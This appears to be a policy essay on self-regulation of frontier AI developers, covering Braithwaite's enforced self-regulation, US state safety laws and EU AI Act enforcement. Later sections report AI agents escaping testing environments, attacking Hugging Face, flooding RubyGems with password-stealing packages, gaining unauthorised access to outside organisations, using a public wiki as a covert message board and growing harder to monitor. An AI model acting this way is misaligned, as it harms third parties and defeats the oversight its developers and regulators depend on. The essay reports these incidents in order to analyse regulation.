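A little sympathy for the firm therefore helps. An agency that gives the firm's result a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 is reasonable with honest firms and still punishes cheats. Above 0.5, it tolerates cheating. Other payoffs can reverse the order of the two thresholds. If the four results are 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the agency begins to tolerate cheats at a weight of 0.2 but stops hounding honest firms only at 0.4, so no degree of capture makes it both reasonable with honest firms and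 tough on cheats.

Tripartism makes the harmful kind of capture more expensive. In the table's example, a firm facing a strict agency gains 2 if it can cheat and get away with it, so winning over the agency is worthwhile if that costs 1. If two other groups also have full rights to enforce the law, and each also costs 1 to win over, the firm has to win over all three, because any one of them can take it to court. It would then spend 3 to gain 2, and some campaigners can't be bought at all.

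The groups also put pressure on the government, which helps counter mutual free-riding. An agency that ignores an offence knows that a group with the same file can embarrass it or bring the case in its place. Braithwaite's 1982 plan gave officials many duties but included few safeguards against neglect.

Some public-interest groups might prefer a glorious fight to a good settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this was mostly because groups were excluded, since a group that never sees the evidence or the negotiations can offer its members little except protest. They also pointed to the opposite problem in Rees's study of joint worker-manager safety committees, where a superintendent might simply announce decisions and the workers would defer. Firms might capture the groups too, so members should be able to see what their representatives agreed to and replace them, and rival groups should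 be able to compete for the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed trying tripartism out and did not claim it was ready for use.

### A developer's rule on biological misuse

To see how a rule for a frontier AI developer might go through the whole process, suppose a legislature has banned the release of any model that would give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon.

The developer drafts its own rule. Under the rule, staff will switch off the model's safeguards before each release and ask it a fixed set of questions about obtaining and growing pathogens. They will also run a trial in which novices plan harmless laboratory work, some with the model and some without it. If the novices with the model do "substantially" better, the developer will not release it until outside testers have tried for two weeks to get round the safeguards and failed.

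The agency sends the draft back because it does not put a number on "substantially" and covers new models but not updates to old ones. A rival has also promised four weeks of outside testing. University biologists comment that the novices had only an hour with the model, when a real attacker would have months. The public cannot see the test questions, because a list of the questions most useful to a weapon-maker is itself dangerous, so a public-interest group would need vetted experts to read the full file. The developer submits a second draft with a 20 per cent threshold, four weeks of testing and a longer trial, and the agency approves it.

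The compliance unit now checks the test records. It might adapt the drug manager's method by mixing a few dangerous answers written by experts into the model's output to see whether the graders catch them.

In their third week, the outside testers break the model's safeguards. A repair will take a month, and a competitor is about to release. The head of product wants to release now and repair later, but the compliance director objects. If the chief executive backs the director, the agency never hears of the dispute. If the chief executive overrules the director, the director must tell the agency. The report must arrive before the release, because revoking the company's licence afterwards would not bring back copies of the model that had already spread. The agency can spend a day trying to persuade the company to wait, and then suspend the release.

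If the company releases the model anyway, it commits an offence even if nobody ever misuses it. There is a precedent in a case against Chrysler, which had built cars that departed from the specifications in its approved emissions certificate. The court upheld the penalties despite Chrysler's argument that the cars still met the federal limits. The director also commits a crime by keeping quiet, and government auditors may find it by comparing the test records with that quarter's declaration.

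The weak point is the approval. Nobody knows whether 20 per cent is the right threshold. An agency without biologists would probably accept whatever number the developer proposed, and the developer could then say that the government had agreed to it.

### Regulators who can't or won't climb

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Baldwin and Black argued that the pyramid is hard for a regulator to use. Officials may not detect the breach. They may lack the staff, legal powers or political support to escalate. Several regulators may deal with one firm and send it conflicting signals, and a firm may care more about its competitors than about any of them. Where a risk is catastrophic, starting with persuasion and working upwards may be the wrong approach.

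The last objection is the easiest to answer. The agency can tie the steps to precautions rather than disasters, as in the example, and can start near the top when a developer skips an important test. Detection is harder, although the compliance unit, the director's duty to report and the public-interest groups all help the agency find violations. Penalties can also take few resources to impose. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how US securities officials persuaded Gulf Oil to pay for an independent lawyer's public report on the company's misconduct by threatening something worse.

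Braithwaite (2005) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that regulators in states with little capacity can escalate by recruiting allies, such as campaign groups, other firms or other regulators, instead of imposing penalties they lack the resources to enforce. An AI regulator might enlist insurers or the companies that rent out computing power. Allies can make up for missing staff, but they can't revoke a licence. They also don't help when a government thinks its leading developer is vital to competition with another country, because the developer can then reasonably guess that it will never face the penalties at the top of the pyramid.

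Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of how Australia's competition regulator dealt with cartels, describes a subtler difficulty. It starts from an older problem, the deterrence trap, in which a fine large enough to deter an offence is more than the company can pay. If neglect saves a company $100 million and inspectors catch one case in twenty, only a fine above $2 billion will deter it, and that would bankrupt a smaller company. A regulator can avoid the deterrence trap by appealing to conscience and treating the offence as a moral wrong, but this works only if business and politicians agree that it is wrong. In the compliance trap they don't, so companies see tough enforcement as unfair and complain to ministers, and the regulator loses the support it needs to keep going.

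Failing to run an AI safety test looks like a technicality until something goes wrong, so an AI regulator could easily fall into this trap. Escalating patiently, with plenty of warning, would help the regulator look fair, and public-interest groups could explain why the test mattered. Still, a regulator can't create a moral consensus alone. It would probably be in a stronger position after a serious accident, but it would need to start before then.

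### Principles first or rules first?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written before the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect, examines how detailed the law on frontier AI should be. Lawmakers could adopt a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities by a set method. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date more quickly and encourage box-ticking.

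They recommended starting with principles, having regulators closely watch how developers meet them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. The law could become more specific as knowledge improved. They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to improve them.

Schuett and colleagues' proposal is close to Braithwaite's scheme, because the developer works out the details under supervision. But in Braithwaite's scheme the developer's own rules have the force of law, so a prosecutor has to prove only that the company skipped a test its rules required. Braithwaite had looked at laws requiring companies to publish "true and fair" accounts. Prosecutors struggled to enforce them, because a company could always find an eminent accountant to call its methods acceptable. Developers could use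 the same defence against a "safe and secure" requirement, since AI experts disagree at least as much as accountants do. Schuett and colleagues' proposal would eventually produce enforceable detail, but until then the regulator would have to win arguments about what safety means against the people who know the model best.

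## Do US state laws make AI developers' own safety rules binding?

State laws make developers' own safety rules partly binding. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. But no official has to approve the framework first, and a developer can rewrite it at any time.

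California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) followed in December, and the state amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

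| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties a year later |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Attorney General |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
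| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year |

### Who must write what

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations include later fine-tuning, and the revenue includes affiliates' revenue.

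The revenue test leaves a gap, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it had anything to sell. New York's act originally based coverage on computing costs, but National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that legislators agreed to replace this with the $500 million revenue test. In California, smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

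SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

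The framework must cover ten topics. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The other seven topics are outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, the use of recognised standards, the risks of using models internally, and how the company updates the framework.

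This is a list of subjects a developer must discuss, with no minimum standard for any of them. A developer must define its thresholds but may set them at any level. It must also describe its approach to outside testing, but could probably comply by writing that it uses outside testers when it sees fit.

Most large developers had to change little. The legislature noted that the major companies already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. The important addition was the requirement to "comply with" the framework. A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk mainly embarrassment, or perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving its customers. In California it now also risks a penalty specifically for not following it.

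### How much of Braithwaite's model is there?

| Step in Braithwaite's model | State laws |
|---|---|
| The firm must write its own rules | Yes |
| The legislature sets a minimum standard for them | No, only a list of topics |
| The public comments on the draft | No, the public sees the finished version |
| An agency approves the draft or sends it back | No |
| The firm sets up an independent compliance unit | Not required, but the framework must describe internal governance |
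| Government inspectors audit that unit | No, though Illinois will require a private audit |
| The compliance director must report being overruled | No, but SB 53 protects safety staff who choose to report |
| The state punishes breaches of the firm's rules | Yes, with civil penalties and no criminal charge |
| Having no rules costs more than breaking them | No, SB 53 has one maximum for both |

The laws therefore require developers to write, publish and follow safety rules, but they provide for little inspection and don't require regulators to approve the rules. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't require any official to review the frameworks that developers post on their websites. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the full text for five years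 but don't have to send it to the state.

California relies more on employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. Braithwaite's model would make it a crime for a compliance director to keep quiet, but SB 53 does not require safety staff to report, and many people would rather not report their employer.

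New York comes closest to having a supervising agency. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and share enforcement with the Attorney General. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. It might use that power to turn the list of topics into something like a minimum standard, but the limits of that power are untested.

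### Outside auditors in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, places the framework duty in the same later phase.

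California also considered making large developers hire an independent auditor, but it dropped this requirement from SB 53 before the bill became law. A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The Illinois auditor must be an independent third party, which rules out Braithwaite's arrangement, where the inspectors were the firm's own employees. But the developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it. An auditor with no other tie to the company may still want its contract renewed, and a ban on financial interests would not remove that motive.

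The audit also checks compliance, much of it with the developer's own framework. If the framework commits the developer to two weeks of outside testing, an auditor can check that the testing lasted two weeks, but a compliance audit may never assess whether that was long enough. Audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its promises, but they will do much less to strengthen weak ones.

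### Lowering the bar

A developer that doesn't want to meet its own standard can lower the standard and then comply with it.

Suppose a company's framework commits it not to release a model that makes novices more than 20 per cent better at planning laboratory work with pathogens. A new model makes them 30 per cent better, so releasing it would violate the framework and expose the company to a penalty. The company raises the threshold to 40 per cent on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The public might therefore not learn about the new threshold until almost a month after the release.

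A few provisions make this harder. By the time it releases a model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so outsiders might notice the 30 per cent. It must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the company updates it, so a company that had promised a board vote on every change would have to hold one, though it could have left that promise out. SB 53 sets no standard for the company's justification, and no official can reject it as inadequate.

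Developers have loosened their frameworks. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before any of these laws existed, and added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. A developer with such a clause can relax its safeguards without changing its framework.

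The clearer case under SB 53 is Anthropic's. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. It published the new version of its safety rules and explained its reasons, which is all the law requires for such a change. Under Braithwaite's scheme, an agency would have had to approve the new version. The agency could have refused, or it could have acted on Anthropic's argument about competitors by requiring the same commitment from all of them, which no company can do.

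The penalties may even encourage weak frameworks, because a company can be punished for breaking each specific promise it makes. Its lawyers will probably prefer "we aim to test thoroughly" to "we will test for four weeks". Publicity encourages stronger commitments, and Anthropic's decision was covered even in a video game magazine. But that coverage came after the company had made its decision, and a smaller change in the wording of a threshold would probably attract none.

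### Why leave the rules to developers?

The best defence of these laws is that governments don't yet know which rules to write. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices while they disclose evidence to help lawmakers write better rules. California's Department of Technology must also recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of who and what is covered.

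This approach also saves the state money, because it doesn't have to employ biologists and computer scientists to approve every threshold. And a developer whose threshold turns out to be reckless can't defend it by pointing to government approval.

Publication also lets journalists, rivals and safety researchers compare what companies have promised in their frameworks, and prosecutors can quote those promises. Before SB 53, companies could choose how much to say about their safety practices, or say nothing.

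I find the argument about evidence persuasive only if that evidence becomes available. Singer and colleagues concede that California will have to strengthen its model evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's first year suggests that this concession weakens the argument considerably.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet come into force by December 2026, so the record is California's alone.

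In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The group argued that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, which is the kind of evasion that worried Braithwaite. If an agency had needed to approve the framework, it could have asked for a clearer sentence beforehand.

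A more serious test came in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Yet California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

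Under SB 53's definitions, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only when this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A multi-day break-in with no injuries can fall outside all of these categories, even though the law was meant to collect this kind of evidence.

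California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

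The dispute over information may matter more than the choice of law. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Under Braithwaite's proposal, inspectors would already have been auditing the company's records. California had to request information after the attack and is now disputing OpenAI's responses in court.

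Bonta has announced plans to build the state's expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). But even a well-staffed office could threaten only a modest penalty under SB 53. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and a month's head start on a competitor could easily be worth more. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a court might find many violations in one episode and multiply the penalty. SB 53 also gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and pre-emption is part of the debate over the FRONTIER Act in Congress.

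## How does the EU Code of Practice work, and what stands behind it?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, though this standard is vague. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every developer that puts such a model on the EU market. A developer with a weak framework may therefore be breaking the law even if it follows that framework fully. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer can comply by following a weak framework, because the law sets no standard for the framework to meet.

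### The duties in the Act

Article 53 of the Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the Act's highest category, models with systemic risk.

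Article 55 adds four duties for that class. The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much or how a developer should measure it.

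The Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, and lawmakers added the chapter on models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as the legal research institute LawAI recounts in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The late addition left little time to agree on details, which partly explains why the Act leaves them to a code.

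Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. A developer can rely on an approved code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55 until the EU has a formal technical standard for the same duties. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a developer compare its own measures with the Code's.

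Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself and make them binding on everyone if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. This threat resembles the second pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite, where an industry that fails to regulate itself gets stricter regulation. It gave companies a reason to accept a code, but it was weaker than it looks. The Commission would have had to write detailed rules on a subject where it was short of expertise, so it had its own reasons to accept whatever the drafting produced. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the deadline, and on 1 August the Commission and a board of member-state representatives judged it adequate.

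The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### A thousand commenters and thirteen authors

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code, whereas in co-regulation an industry body often drafts it. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the process, from AI companies, smaller businesses, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May for a finished code.

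The list of risks changed most visibly between drafts. The first draft counted large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third required developers to assess only four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other threats to rights moved to a list of risks that developers could consider if they thought them relevant. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had passed. This was the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe, in a process that the state itself had organised.

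The final version partly reversed this. Assessing the four risks remains compulsory, and a developer must also search systematically for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer still decides for itself which of these others are systemic.

Critics blamed the large American companies for the code's weaker parts. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, reported that model developers could attend special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had much less access. The Future Society, a think tank, said in July that US companies' influence had weakened the final text. It objected especially that the AI Office would see a model's risk assessment only when the model went on sale.

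The later versions of the Code were simpler and easier to follow, as the drafters said. The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final version, largely because the drafters merged them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it fitted their needs, which doesn't address the concern that one group of stakeholders had too much say.

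The charge is plausible but hard to prove, because most of the comments on the drafts never became public. Companies, member states and the Trump administration were all pressing for lighter rules in the spring of 2025, and any of them might have caused a given change. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since one of the largest refused to sign.

Some of the critics now have a role in enforcement. Nicolas Moës, who headed The Future Society when it criticised the Code, is vice-chair of the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission.

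### What a signatory promises

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright explain how to meet Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter explains how to meet Article 55 and applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each risk, the developer divides models into tiers, mostly by capability, and explains what level of risk it accepts and why. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. California, by contrast, only requires developers to publish a redacted version.

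The signatory then looks for risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, and compares the result with its own risk tiers. It promises to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. By the time each model reaches the market, the signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why it judged the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report.

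Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

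| | What the Code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Four compulsory ones, and a search for others | Which of the others are systemic |
| **Tiers** | They must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the current model | Where each tier begins, and how much risk is acceptable |
| **Testing** | State-of-the-art methods that bring out the model's full abilities | The particular tests and the pass marks |
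| **Outside evaluators** | Required, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint, and whether a model is "similarly safe" |
| **Security** | Protection at least against outside criminals and the firm's own staff | Which stronger attackers, such as states, to defend against |
| **Incidents** | A first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | Whether an event is serious enough to report |

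The right-hand column contains most of the decisions that determine how safe a model is. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act has little on deliberate misuse of agents, whereas the Code requires extensive precautions against misuse and theft. They also warn that giving developers so much discretion could weaken the limits on what agents may do.

The California example of the moving threshold would end differently under the Code. Suppose again that a developer raises its limit from 20 to 40 per cent so that it can release a model that makes novices 30 per cent better at planning work with pathogens. The developer has to send the AI Office the new framework and its reasons for the change within five business days, and then a report on the model. The Office can't veto the release in advance. But unlike California's Attorney General under SB 53, it can argue that a 30 per cent improvement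 breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk, even if the new framework allows it. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Office would still have to win its case. Since neither the Act nor the Code defines acceptable risk, the developer would call experts to defend its 40 per cent figure. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the agency would have had this dispute before approving the rule, while the model was still in the laboratory.

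### Who signed

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and Meta still had not signed a year later. No large Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories.

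xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the chapter about catastrophic risk and rejected the one about copyright. The likeliest explanation is that the safety chapter asks for things the leading developers already did, at least on paper, while the copyright chapter could cost them training data. That makes the number of signatures on the safety chapter rather weak evidence that it is demanding.

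Signing brings some advantages. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust", while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But nearly all the developers of the most capable Western models have signed, so if the Office took the promise of trust literally, it would most closely scrutinise the companies outside the Code. Apart from Meta and some Chinese developers, those companies are mostly much less important.

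### What the AI Office can do

For the first year of the new duties, the Office could ask questions but couldn't punish anyone. It received documents and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, where its staff discuss risk assessments and safeguards with a developer. Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. They escalate in steps, much like the enforcement pyramid, and by early December the Office had used only the first step.

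| Article | Power | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **91** | Demand documents and information | Yes, from more than 30 companies |
| **92** | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including source code | None announced |
| **93** | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| **101** | Fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

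According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the Commission's powers, developers can be fined for breaching their duties, giving false or incomplete answers, or refusing access to a model. The fines for bad answers and refused access matter because most of what the Office knows comes from the developers.

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model only if it lacks sufficient information, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. Before the Office asks for access or orders a measure, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments in a dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the way EU competition cases often end. This process is also the closest the Act comes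 to Braithwaite's scheme, since a company proposes a rule for itself, the state accepts it, and breaking it becomes an offence.

The Office doesn't intend to escalate quickly. The European Commission's undated Q&A, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Formal powers are for cases where the dialogues aren't enough. Starting with persuasion fits Ayres and Braithwaite's model, provided that companies believe the Office would use stronger sanctions if persuasion failed.

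### From dialogue to formal questions

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for ignoring the first, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

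More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some companies got no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. So at that stage, cooperation led to lighter treatment.

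OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, in an interview that appears in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

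In November the Office sent both companies more questions, some of which the Scientific Panel had helped to write. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped its containment, whether the escape had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

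Meanwhile, draft procedures published in the autumn would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). In October the AI Office also published plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and on their financial and managerial independence from the developer, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores could limit the freedom the Code gives developers to choose their evaluators, because a company would find it harder to defend choosing a friendly but unqualified one.

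This sequence resembles an enforcement pyramid. The Office tried dialogue, then accepted voluntary documents, and then sent formal questions when the documents fell short. But it escalated only after an attack on another company, and in December it was still asking questions about events from the summer.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore say the Act doesn't cover these tests, according to Constantin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two investigations as a test of whether the Act covers rogue models that escape from the lab.

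LawAI argues that it does. The internal model that did most of the damage was never meant for the public, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. In LawAI's view, once a marketed model is involved, the duty to report covers every model that played a significant part. Some legal scholars also think that a model destined for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement has to wait for the launch. Both arguments could still fail to cover a company that never meant to sell a model in Europe.

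A second gap is in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which was written for AI systems. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would leave out the Hugging Face attack, as SB 53's did in California.

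The Commission's guidelines and the Code fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must report such a breach within five days if their model directly or indirectly led to it. Neither document binds a court, but OpenAI, which had signed the Code, reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. This is the clearest case so far in which the European arrangement produced information that the Californian one did not.

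But OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. Nor has the company said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It did report that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the company admitted it in public. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the definition may explain some of this. A company can also use that uncertainty as an excuse to say little. The Office could remove most of the uncertainty by amending its guidelines.

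### Is the fine large enough?

In the worked game, a fine deters neglect only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than the developer gains from neglect. By that test, the European fine is a far better deterrent than the Californian one. The European maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, the European maximum is fifteen times the Californian one. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the European maximum above €9 billion.

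However, 3 per cent of a year's turnover is only eleven days of revenue. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. Suppose that skipping some safety work lets it release a model a month early and earn an extra €500 million. The maximum fine exceeds that gain if the Office is certain to catch it, but if the Office catches only one case in three, the expected fine is €400 million and the developer profits from neglect. The maximum is also based on turnover in the previous financial year, so a company whose revenue triples in a year would face a maximum of 1 per cent of its current turnover.

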